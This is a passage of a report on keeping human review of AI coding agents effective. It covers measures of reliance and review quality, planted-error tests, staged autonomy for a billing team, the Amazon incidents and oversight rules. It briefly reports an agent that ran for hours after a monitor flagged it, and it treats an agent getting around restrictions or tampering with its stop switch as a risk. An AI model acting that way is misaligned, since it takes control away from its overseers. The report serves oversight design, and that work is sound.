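The numbers of people and the intervals are guesses. No study shows how often a programmer has to practise to keep a skill, so the team should adjust the intervals depending on how well people do. It should also redo the list when somebody leaves, because the departure may leave only one person who can write a billing calculation instead of two.

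### Calculators, search engines and skills worth losing

In 2003, Aimee Ellington reviewed 54 studies of calculators in schools and found that using them did not hinder the development of students' mathematical skills, though many people had expected calculators to ruin students' arithmetic. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* argues that results from earlier technologies weigh against the fear of deskilling, and that there is still little field evidence that AI makes people less capable on their own.

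People are also adapting to AI. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports a survey of 331 Microsoft developers about the new possibilities AI had given them. About 37% described work that had been beyond their reach, and 12% described new kinds of work, such as building for agents and directing them. Developers also reported learning new skills. Because the survey asked what people had gained, it provides little evidence about what they may have lost.

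The comparison with calculators holds for some tasks but not for others. Unlike a calculator or a search engine, an agent also makes decisions for its user, and it makes mistakes often enough that somebody has to catch them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to adapt. But rapid improvement may also remove the need for some of the skills people are struggling to keep.

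People can reasonably give up a skill once the tool that replaces it is reliable enough. Most programmers stopped writing machine code by hand when compilers (programs that translate readable code into machine instructions) became dependable, and few teams would want to go back. The billing team could apply the same standard to its agent. If careful checks of 1,000 similar changes find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 0.3%. That is easily good enough for the invoice page. For code that charges cards, where an error costs $4,000, the team could still lose an average of up to $12 per change, and a single rare fault could cost far more.

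The team has to gather this evidence while it still has people who can recognise an error. Reviewers who have forgotten how a mid-month switch should work might find no mistakes in 1,000 changes even if there are some.

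## Measuring reliance and the quality of human review

Reviewers who report no mistakes may have missed them, so a team has to measure how well it reviews separately from the agent's output. The easiest figures to collect, such as how often people use the agent and how often they approve its work, don't measure review quality.

### Approval rates and usage counts

Suppose the billing agent makes 1,000 changes and 30 of them are faulty. A perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and approves the other 970. A reviewer who reads nothing and rejects 30 changes at random also approves 970, including about 29 of the faulty ones. The 97% approval rate among Claude Code users therefore doesn't show how well they catch errors.

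Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the usual measures of reliance come from experiments in which an AI system gave a single answer and a person accepted or rejected it. But someone who plans a database change with a language model may adopt its table design, reject its timetable and never notice that its first suggestion shaped the whole discussion. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest comparing people's drafts with their final versions, tracking whether they open sources, and checking some results days or weeks later.

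How often people use AI is no better a guide to how well they review its work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a hidden defect but still passed the checks that participants had to run. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 attempts at these tasks. People who often handed multi-step work to AI did no better than people who rarely did. Python skill mattered more. Self-rated beginners fixed 17% of the defects and self-rated advanced programmers fixed 57%, although these groups had only six and seven members.

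### Self-reports

Participants in that experiment were poor judges of their own reviewing. In 34 of the 43 tasks in which they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Of the 16 people who caught one defect and missed the other, 10 said they had been more thorough on the one they caught. A team could ask reviewers whether they checked a change more or less carefully than usual, but shouldn't use the answers to compare reviewers with each other.

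People also misjudge how much they use AI and how much it helps. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments, with 2,691 participants in total, on small tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or finding a spelling mistake. People who only said how they would prefer to do the tasks chose AI for 33% of them, while a separate group who did the tasks with a chatbot available used it for 47%. For the easier tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%.

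In the second experiment, people expected AI to save an average of 55.7 seconds per task. It saved 7.5 seconds, which could be due to chance, and it added ten seconds on the easier tasks. In the third experiment, people who were assigned to use AI for two tasks chose it for 44.5% of the next ones, compared with 27.7% among people who started by working alone. Using AI also weakened people's correct belief that working alone was faster.

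The study compared averages from two groups, so it does not show that any individual misjudged their own use. The first group also stated a preference rather than a forecast, while the second had a chatbot directly below the answer box. All the tasks took under five minutes, so the results are little evidence of whether an agent saves time on a day's programming. They are still a good reason to check a staff survey about AI use against actual records.

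### The offloading score

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, try to measure how much of the work a person hands over. The offloading score is the estimated share of a task's steps that a tool saved the user from doing. The calculation has three stages:

1. Software records the user's clicks, keystrokes and screen. A language model turns the recording into a list of n steps, such as "write a test" or "read the error message".
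2. A language model identifies the steps that involved AI. For each one, it estimates the steps an average person would have taken to get the same result without AI.
3. Putting those estimates in place of the AI-assisted steps gives a longer list of m steps. The tool has saved m − n of them, so the score is

(m − n) / m

Suppose a developer makes a billing change in 30 steps, six of them with AI. Without AI, those six would have taken 26 steps and the other 24 would have stayed the same, so the whole change would have taken m = 24 + 26 = 50 steps. The score is (50 − 30) / 50 = 0.4, which means the tool saved the developer 40% of the steps.

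To test the score, the researchers varied time pressure, because earlier studies had found that people rely more on tools when they are under it. They hired 40 freelance developers to build small web applications, let them use any AI tools they liked, and gave half of them one hour and the other half four. The average score was 0.451 with the one-hour limit and 0.308 with the four-hour limit (p = 0.018, meaning a difference this large would be unlikely if the time limit had no effect).

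Simpler measures did not reliably separate the groups. The share of code that came from AI was 15% in the one-hour group and 5% in the four-hour group (p = 0.072), and self-reported mental effort was almost identical. With only 40 people, the difference between 0.072 and the offloading score's p-value is weak evidence that the offloading score is the better measure. Both groups took about the same number of AI-assisted steps, 17 and 18 on average, but the four-hour group did more work by hand alongside those steps, which may account for much of its lower score.

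### Heavy offloading without over-reliance

After finishing, the developers answered ten questions about how their own programs worked. Those with higher offloading scores remembered slightly less, but the correlation was only −0.145, which could easily be due to chance in a group this small.

Eleven developers had moderate to high scores and still remembered their code well. Without them, the correlation was −0.440. That figure is weak evidence, because leaving out people who don't fit a trend makes almost any trend look stronger. Five of the 11 said they had used AI for features they didn't know how to build, and one described planning back and forth with the tool to avoid settling on a single approach. They seem to have handed over a lot of work while learning from the result.

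Heavy offloading becomes over-reliance only when the person accepts something wrong or loses something they needed to keep, such as an understanding of the code that charges customers' cards. A team that uses the offloading score therefore also has to measure the outcome it cares about.

The score also has limits. It counts steps, so designing a refund rule may count no more than renaming a file. It is based on an average person, although an expert may need 10 steps where a beginner needs 40. A language model estimates the steps a person would need without AI. Human judges found more than 85% of a sample of these steps plausible, but plausible steps may not be accurate. Padmakumar and colleagues validated the score only against time pressure and only on programming.

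The measure may also suit agents poorly. If a single request to an agent replaces 500 steps of work, a developer who accepts the result in one more step scores 499/501, or 0.996, while one who spends ten steps checking it scores 499/510, or 0.978. The scores are nearly the same, even though only the second developer checked the result.

### Behavioural signs

Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing review time with the complexity of what is being reviewed, because a reviewer who takes four minutes over both a new invoice font and a new refund rule has probably stopped reading closely. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. Some of that difference is the time it takes to fix a defect. The successful participants also spent more of their time not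 typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, so keystroke counts would have been misleading. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish good reviews from bad ones.

A falling rate of disagreement with the agent can also be a warning, unless the agent has simply improved.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose tracking whether reviewers ask for more evidence when the stakes rise. Much depends on what they ask for. Participants with a hidden defect in front of them nearly always did some extra checking, but many of their checks could not have exposed it:

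| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects without a targeted check. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the customer should then owe nothing.

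In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of over-reliance in people's clicks, scrolling and typing. Their 77 participants used a chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give false information, and they measured how far it affected each person's answers.

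Over-reliant participants pasted long passages without editing them, five or six times a minute in the trip-planning task, while careful participants pasted one to three times and sometimes revised the text. Careful participants also read the task closely before starting and made precise edits, whereas over-reliant participants scrolled quickly to a prominent spot and pasted. In the ranking task, over-reliant participants went back to the chatbot for each item. Some hesitated and questioned it, then gave in. One described discussing a disagreement with it and said "it convinced me". The researchers had told the chatbot to defend its errors, so asking it for reasons was not an independent check.

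Beginners, unmotivated people and people in a hurry may behave in the same ways, and each task had a 15-minute limit. The hesitation pattern came from only nine people. The researchers say they have too little data to build a model that predicts over-reliance. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar link among students using a code completion tool. Those who accepted more suggestions with the tab key did worse on attention checks, and those who spent longer on suggestions did better. Signs like these are a reason to suggest a break or show the reviewer more evidence, but not to conclude that someone is careless.

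### Planted errors as routine practice

Planting errors in reviewers' work directly measures whether they catch faults. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes two precedents. The US Transportation Security Administration projects fake weapon images onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator knows but they do not. The paper recommends similar tests for the people who review agents' work at AI companies, and reports that nobody has published one for the staff who work behind those companies' automated monitors. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, suggests in its *Human review* guidance "mystery shopping" exercises that give reviewers deliberately misleading information.

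On the billing team, someone who isn't reviewing that week could copy one of the agent's changes and add a fault the service has had before, such as rounding a charge every day instead of once. The copy joins the normal review queue. As soon as the reviewer decides, they learn that it was a test and see what they missed.

Feedback may improve reviewing. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round of three tasks and 51% in the second, after seeing their results. They made extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks led them to the defect. Practice may explain part of the gain. Any extra alertness may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The latter figure comes from only six people, but the result is a reason to spread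 planted errors through the year rather than hold one annual exercise.

Small tests cannot rank individual reviewers. If a reviewer catches 11 of 20 planted errors, or 55%, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 34% to 74% (the 95% interval). A colleague who catches 14 of 20 has an interval of 48% to 85%, so the team can't tell which of them is better. At one planted error a week, collecting 20 results for a reviewer takes about five months. If all six team members together catch 66 of 120, the interval narrows to about 46% to 64%, which is narrow enough to show that the team misses a lot of errors.

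A reviewer's measured performance also depends on how difficult the errors are. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the share of participants who fixed a defect ranged from 8% for one task to 75% for another, so a reviewer who happens to get easier errors will look better. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, a study of the airport tests, recommends pooling results, using a large and representative set of test items, and allowing for their difficulty.

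Reviewers probably catch a larger share of planted errors than of real ones. Pistillo and colleagues note that people behave differently when they suspect a test, and people can become better at finding errors when there are more of them (the prevalence effect). Reviewers also can't catch faults that never reach them, so the team should plant some errors before the automated check and count how many get past both the check and the reviewer.

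Pistillo and colleagues would also measure how long people take to respond. In an incident OpenAI disclosed, an automated monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent ran for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it.

### Counting false alarms

A reviewer who rejects every change catches all 20 planted errors, so the team also has to count false alarms, meaning sound changes that the reviewer rejects. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors, because a test that scores only the errors caught "rewards suspicion". For the billing team, the equivalent is a correct change that looks odd, such as a negative invoice for a customer who is owed a refund.

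The paper borrows a formula from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell good from bad from a general readiness to reject:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

H is the share of faulty changes that the reviewer rejects, F is the share of sound changes rejected, and Φ⁻¹ converts each share into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. A d′ of zero means that the reviewer can't tell faulty changes from sound ones. The formula has no finite value when either share is 0% or 100%, so the paper adds 0.5 to each count of rejections and 1 to each total.

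| Invented reviewer | Faulty changes rejected | Sound changes rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 11 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 1.30 |
| Suspicious | 16 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 1.16 |
| Rejects everything | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 |

The suspicious reviewer catches five more errors than the selective one but is no better at telling good changes from bad. Out of 1,000 real changes, 30 of them with errors, the suspicious reviewer would catch about 7.5 more errors and reject about 240 more good changes. At the earlier prices of $4,000 for an accepted error and $320 for a rejected good change, the extra errors caught would save $30,000, and the extra rejections would cost nearly $78,000. The suspicious reviewer would be the better choice for code where an accepted error costs far more.

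Changes to the review page can change how suspicious reviewers are without improving their judgement. According to *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), accuracy and agreement rates can hide a shift in how much evidence people require before they decide. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) proposes that longer records of an AI system's work make people reject more correct results, because there is more to verify. A team that adds detail to its review page should check whether reviewers are rejecting more correct results as well as catching more errors.

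### Audits and unassisted tests

Planted errors test only for faults that somebody thought to plant. An audit can find others by having a second person re-examine a random sample of past approvals, preferably without knowing who approved them. Suppose reviewers rejected 20 faulty changes out of 1,000, and an audit of 200 of the 980 approved changes finds two more faults. That suggests about ten faults among all the approved changes, so reviewers caught about 20 of 30, or 67%. Because the audit found only two, the true figure could be from roughly 36% to 88%. An audit can miss faults that take months to appear, or that the auditor is no better at spotting than the original reviewer.

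The ICO recommends keeping a log of when and why reviewers override an AI system. The billing team could use such a log to check which rejections were justified and estimate how often false alarms occur in ordinary work.

The team needs unassisted tests to measure what people can do without the agent, because planted errors and audits don't show this. Testing should start before people come to depend on the agent. The team could prepare two old faults of similar difficulty, give half the team one and half the other, and swap them three months later. If everyone got the same fault in the second test, an easier one could look like an improvement in skill. The tests should not come straight after a long session with the agent, because a temporary drop in performance could distort the result.

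The team can measure comprehension by asking questions about its own code, as Padmakumar and colleagues did. "What happens if the bank replies after the second attempt?" is better than a question about a function's name, which anyone can look up. People should be able to see the code when they answer, but not ask the agent about it.

### Surveillance, gaming and escaped errors

Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that a company could reuse the data to judge people's performance. This problem is greatest with the offloading score, which requires recording the screen and every keystroke and may capture private messages and customers' details. A team could calculate the score only for volunteers, delete the recordings immediately afterwards and let each person see only their own result. Planted errors and audits need much less data.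 Reviewers can receive their results privately, while managers see only team totals, which are more reliable than individual results.

People will also adapt to whatever the company rewards. If it sets a target for review time, they can leave the page open while they do something else. If it wants more disagreement, they can object to trivial details. If a bonus depends on planted errors, colleagues may warn one another about them, or look only for the kinds of fault that are usually planted. This is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Using a missed error to trigger a break or training, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, is safer than letting it affect pay.

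A planted error can also do damage if a reviewer approves it and it goes live. Airport screeners don't face this danger, because the planted weapon is only an image on the screen. The billing team should put the error only in the copy that the reviewer sees, and have the release software block that copy even if the reviewer approves it. The vendor in Anthropic's tester study took a similar precaution. The team should first test the block with a harmless change, keep planted errors out of urgent fixes, and delete each one the same day, before a colleague or the agent copies the code into something else.

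### A measure for each kind of risk

Collecting all these measures would take a team a lot of time, and the team could end up watching its staff more closely than its agent. One measure for each kind of risk is enough to start with, provided the result can change what the team does.

| Kind of risk | Measure | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that pass unchecked | The shares of planted errors and of sound changes that the team rejects | Whether to change how people review, for example with clearer prompts, shorter shifts or more automatic tests |
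| Lost comprehension | The share of questions about a component that people answer correctly without the agent | Which parts of the code need a walkthrough or a second person who knows them |
| Lost skill | Success and time on an unassisted fault-finding test, compared with the same people's earlier results | Which skills need more practice, and how often |

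## The order in which a team can introduce safeguards

A team of six cannot introduce every safeguard in a week, and some safeguards are much less useful if they are introduced late. If the billing team could start again with an agent not yet connected to anything, it would have to decide what to do before the agent's first change and how quickly to give the agent more freedom afterwards. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can deliberately choose an agent's level of autonomy, so it need not grow with the agent's capability.

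No published trial appears to have compared different orders for introducing safeguards. The order below is inferred from findings that mostly concern single safeguards, and a team with good reasons could change it.

### Reasons for an order

Safeguards against irreversible harm should come first, because it can happen in seconds. Withholding the agent's permission to delete customer records might take an hour, and it works however tired the developer is. Mitchell and colleagues point out that breaks, audits and planted errors also don't depend on the overseer's judgement in the moment, so they remain useful as that judgement declines.

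The team should measure what share of planted errors its reviewers catch before it relaxes control, because it can't tell from the number of real faults they find how many they missed. Suppose they find three faults in 160 changes, and real faults are about as hard to spot as planted ones. If the reviewers catch 75% of planted errors, the changes probably contained about four faults, a rate of 2.5%. If they catch only 14%, the changes probably contained about 21 faults, a rate of 13%.

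A team can't go back and measure what people could do before they had an agent. If the billing team first tests its members in month nine and they take 40 minutes to trace a fault, it won't know whether they used to take 25.

Practice, walkthroughs and training for newcomers are worth starting early, even though they bring little visible benefit in the first month. People need to have practised before the agent fails, and it is easier to understand 20 changes a week as they arrive than to work through a thousand of them a year later.

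The main argument against starting with so many safeguards is that people abandon the ones that slow them down, as many developers have done with approval prompts. The team can reduce this risk by giving the agent less work at first, which leaves time to check that work properly.

### Five stages for the billing team

**All the figures in the next two tables are illustrative.** They are based on assumed times of half an hour to review a change and one hour for each planted error, with half an hour to prepare it and half an hour to review it.

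| Stage | Safeguards | Owner | Hours a week | Evidence needed to move on | Trigger to step back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before deployment** (2 weeks) | List of tasks by damage and reversibility, limited permissions, tested backup, named reviewers, unassisted skill test | Team lead and database administrator | 18 | The backup restores, the agent's account cannot delete customer records or charge cards, and everyone has taken the test | Any failed check delays the start |
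| **Pilot** (8 weeks) | A person reviews every change, planted errors, weekly practice, walkthroughs | Senior developer | 25 | Reviewers catch at least 30 of 40 planted errors, and no serious fault reaches customers | The agent gets around a restriction: switch it off and fix the permissions |
| **Limited autonomy** (12 weeks) | Automatic checks replace review for low-damage, reversible changes, with an audit of one in ten | Senior developer, with an auditor from another team | 25 | Audits find no serious fault, and the automatic checks stop a set of known harmful commands | An unreviewed change costs a customer money, or reviewers catch fewer than 10 of the last 20 planted errors |
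| **Wider use** (6 months) | More kinds of reversible change without review, two people who know each component, protected tasks for newcomers | Team lead, with the same auditor | 32 | Unassisted test results are no worse than at the start, and two people can explain each important component | Results fall in two tests in a row, or a component has only one person who knows it |
| **Steady operation** | The same safeguards with fewer planted errors, and a recovery drill every three months | A different developer each quarter, with the same auditor | 25 | None, but the team reviews the plan every three months | A new model, payment provider or tax rule |

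The hours come from this breakdown:

| | Before deployment | Pilot | Limited autonomy | Wider use | Steady operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the agent makes each week | 0 | 20 | 60 | 120 | 120 |
| Changes a person reviews each week | 0 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 20 |
| Hours reviewing them | 0 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Hours auditing unreviewed changes | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Hours on planted errors | 0 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
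| Hours on practice and tests without AI | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Hours on walkthroughs | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Hours on permissions and automatic checks | 15 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| **Total hours** | **18** | **25** | **25** | **32** | **25** |

Twenty-five hours a week is about a tenth of the team's time and costs $2,000 at the earlier rate of $80 an hour. This time covers its cost if it prevents one $4,000 error every two weeks, without counting the value of the skills it preserves.

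Before deployment, the team sorts the agent's tasks by how much damage a mistake could do and whether it could be undone, as it would to decide which approval prompts to keep. An agent that can't charge cards can still prepare a list of charges, which a separate program written and tested by people then checks and sends. Somebody also works out a few bills by hand, so that the team can check the results of the first change against them.

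Reviewing every change in the pilot is useful even though Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands, because the reviews show how good the agent and its reviewers are, while the permissions provide most of the protection. People also review finished changes, not every command. Catching 30 of 40 planted errors is a demanding standard, because participants in the experiment with hidden defects fixed only 39% of them. A team that catches 30 could still have a true catch rate anywhere from about 60% to 86%. Planted errors make up a fifth of what reviewers see during the pilot, so reviewers will probably catch a smaller share later, when faults are rarer. A team that falls short of the standard should improve its tests and review page before it gives the agent more work.

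With limited autonomy, about 40 changes a week go live unreviewed, and the auditor examines 48 of them over 12 weeks. Even if none has a fault, the true error rate could still be about 6%. That rate is acceptable for invoice layout, where an error might cost $100 to fix and the average loss would be at most $6 per change. For code that charges cards, the average loss could reach $240 per change, so the same clean audit would not justify dropping the $40 review.

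The wider-use stage lasts longest, at six months, because some faults and most losses of skill take months to appear. It should include a busy period, such as the end of the tax year, because the team can't tell from quiet months alone whether the agent can handle unusual bills.

In steady operation, the team's evidence is still about the particular agent it tested. A new model may fail in different places even if it is better on average, so when the developer releases one, the team could put its riskier tasks back into the pilot for two weeks.

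The team should return to the previous stage after one serious event, but move to the next stage only after weeks of evidence. It can usually go back for one kind of task at a time. If a change to refunds goes wrong, people start reviewing all refund changes again, while review of invoice page changes stays the same. Returning to full review for every kind of task would take 60 hours a week at 120 changes, five times what the team spends reviewing during wider use. The team would therefore also have to make the agent produce fewer changes, or tired reviewers would approve most of them unread.

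### How autonomy grows without a plan

People often relax control out of habit. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed usage data from Claude Code and from agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one uninterrupted stretch of work by the agent.)

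Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step. That is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of errors caught. About 32% of them supplied missing context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow or doing too much, and some people stopped it because they had enough help to continue alone. People who no longer approve each step may also have longer turns, which give them more time to interrupt. The Decoder, a technology news site, reads the same figures as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

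The default settings at the time also required manual approval, so some of the change may just be people adjusting the product to their taste.

People also seem to supervise agents less as tasks get harder. Among the other companies' agents, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Claude estimated these figures from the records and sometimes counted human involvement where there was none, so the true shares may be lower.

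A person can interrupt an agent that is slowly going wrong, but an interruption comes too late for a delete command that finishes in seconds. Anthropic classed 0.8% of actions as irreversible. At that rate, a fixed stop before every irreversible action would produce about eight prompts per 1,000 actions, few enough for someone to read properly. A billing service may have more irreversible actions because it moves money.

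A team shouldn't count on the agent to stop itself. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification in only 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. Users also objected to the result after roughly 46% of prompts, which suggests that many were checking at least the outcome. In separate data, Anthropic found the opposite pattern, with Claude Code pausing to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it.

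### Letting software adjust the autonomy

Software could also decide when to relax control. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes an experimental coding agent that uses a developer's past decisions to learn when to ask for approval. The researchers first surveyed 21 engineers who used coding agents. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, 12 worried about losing their own understanding of the code, and 11 wanted the agent to check in at important milestones.

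Hedwig compares each proposed action with fixed rules, such as never writing to a particular folder. A statistical model then scores the action using 13 features, including the size of the change, how much of the system it could affect, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. In the paper's demonstration, an action that scores above 0.90 runs silently. An action that scores between 0.20 and 0.90 runs and appears in a summary afterwards. If the score is below 0.20, the agent has to ask the developer first. The model adjusts after each decision, and the developer can withdraw trust from one area of the code without resetting trust in the rest.

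Shukla and colleagues tested this on two small programming tasks with 11 changes between them. They gave Hedwig an invented history of decisions by a cautious developer, and another AI model, acting as a judge, marked four changes that such a developer would want to see. Hedwig asked before all four and before two others. Claude Code, which had written instructions instead of a history, asked before two of the four. With a permissive developer's history, Hedwig asked four times, although the judge had marked no changes that required asking. Each result comes from a single run, and no real developers took part.

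The larger problem is that Hedwig learns from the developer's approvals. If a tired developer approves everything, the model will probably learn to request approval less often, just when the developer most needs help. It also doesn't yet take into account whether an action is reversible. In the paper's illustration, one of the model's weights moved the wrong way, so riskier kinds of change came to count slightly more towards automatic approval for the cautious developer.

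The billing team could borrow the three bands and the option to withdraw trust from one area, but it should base any increase in autonomy on audits and planted errors instead of past approvals. Software could tighten control automatically, while a named person decides when to relax it.

### Who reviews, and what they gain from approval

A reviewer needs enough expertise to recognise a fault. Mitchell and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, add that reviewers must want to do the job well and must be rewarded for doing so. A reviewer should not benefit when the work is approved. For example, a developer who has promised customers mid-month plan changes by Friday has a reason to approve the work in time.

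These requirements conflict in a small team. The people who know the billing code best also want its new features to go live, while a developer from another team has no stake in the deadline but may not know how a refund works. A billing developer who did not request the change could review it, and the developer from the other team could audit a sample later. For code that moves money, somebody from finance could also check the resulting bills. Any reviewer should be able to stop a release without asking the person who promised it.

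Pay and promotion can undo all of these safeguards. A company that counts reviews per week rewards people for reading less. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and rewarding good oversight. However, a bonus for catching planted errors would be easy to game.

Amazon's experience shows why companies keep using measures that are easy to collect. A memo to its software engineers, published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), said they should preferably be judged by long-term outcomes. These are slow to appear and hard to measure, so some parts of Amazon have counted AI use, code changes and reviews instead. The memo calls such measures "deeply flawed" and warns that using them as targets could increase costs and complexity, but it also reports that they correlate well with the results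 that matter. That correlation may exist partly because the strongest teams adopted AI first, and it could weaken once people know they are being measured.

The billing team can avoid the worst of this by scheduling review time in advance. If the plan already includes the 10 hours a week, a reviewer who spends 50 minutes on a difficult change doesn't fall behind on other work.

### Safeguards after trouble at Amazon

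Amazon tightened its checks after its systems failed. In March 2026, its retail website had four high-severity incidents in a week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer series of incidents. Somebody deleted the reference before the meeting about those incidents.

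Amazon disputes much of this coverage, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have.

The company then began a 90-day "code safety reset". According to NDTV, which cites Business Insider, the reset covered 335 of the most important systems, which directly affect retail customers. Engineers had to get two reviews and document their changes before deploying them. Roytburg also cites a CNBC report that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, planned "controlled friction" for the most critical parts of the shopping site and acknowledged that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established.

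Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that senior engineers at Amazon would have to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. But Amazon said it is inaccurate to suggest that every such change now needs senior approval, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*.

If Amazon's account is right, a person caused the problem by acting on bad advice, so even a perfect review of AI-written code would have missed it. A link to the wiki behind the advice might have exposed the problem if the engineer had noticed how old the wiki was. Limiting how far one mistake can spread would have helped whether a person or an AI made the mistake, which supports introducing those limits first. The reset also selected systems by their importance to customers rather than by whether AI had written the code, which is a sensible way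 to ration reviewers' time.

There appears to be no public account of whether the reset worked. Outages would probably have become less frequent after such a bad week anyway, so fewer outages in the spring would be weak evidence that it did. Amazon also had thousands of engineers to choose second reviewers from. A six-person team that discovers in month nine that it needs two reviews of everything may have to stop using the agent for a while.

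### Teams with less or more at stake

Suppose two people use an agent to build an internal chart of weekly sales, where an error costs about $50. If 3% of changes contain an error and a review catches 60% of them, a $40 review prevents an average of 90 cents in losses. These two can skip the pilot. They can give the agent limited autonomy once they have a private working copy, a backup and an agent account that can read sales figures but not change them. They also don't need a skill baseline if they could discard the chart and build another. They should reconsider when the stakes rise, for example when managers start using the chart to set pay.

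A hospital would spend much longer on the early stages. A cancer clinic could begin with a trial in which specialists make their own treatment plans before seeing the AI's (pre-commitment). The trial would measure how often the two disagree and how well the specialists plan unaided. No automatic test can establish that a plan suits a particular patient, and judging a plan takes much the same expertise as making one. Anthropic expects people to move from approving to monitoring more slowly in such fields. The clinic might let an agent book appointments unsupervised after a few months but always require a specialist to approve a radiation dose.

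The hospital should also agree on practice time before the AI system arrives. Once it has planned its staffing around the time the system saves, an hour of planning by hand looks like a loss, as it did to the administrator at the clinics that Ehsan and colleagues studied.

A bank probably already has a rule that whoever enters a large payment can't also approve it, and it can build on this rule by treating the agent as the person who enters the payment. Because payments are hard to recall, the bank could cap the amount an agent may send and raise the cap slowly. People outside the lending and payments teams could carry out the audits. Some harms show up only across many customers, such as a pattern of unfair loan refusals that each look reasonable. The bank's triggers for stepping back should therefore include changes in overall results as well as individual errors.

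### What official rules require

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets detailed requirements for human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that assesses people's creditworthiness and AI in many medical devices. The billing agent would probably not be classed as high-risk.

Article 14 requires companies to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems, such as banks or hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These organisations must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

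EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, they agreed to postpone them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework asks organisations to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, and lists four triggers: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. For the billing team, these might be a new refund rule, a deletion, a thousand refunds within an hour, and any single refund above $500. In a case study of the agent OpenClaw, the authority also recommends putting the stop switch on a separate system that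 the agent can't tamper with. The team can set that up before deployment, along with the permissions.

Anthropic argues that it is too early for rules to prescribe specific forms of oversight, and that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells an agent and benefits from lighter rules, but the evidence on approval fatigue supports its point about approving every action. Neither Article 14 nor the Singapore framework requires such approval.

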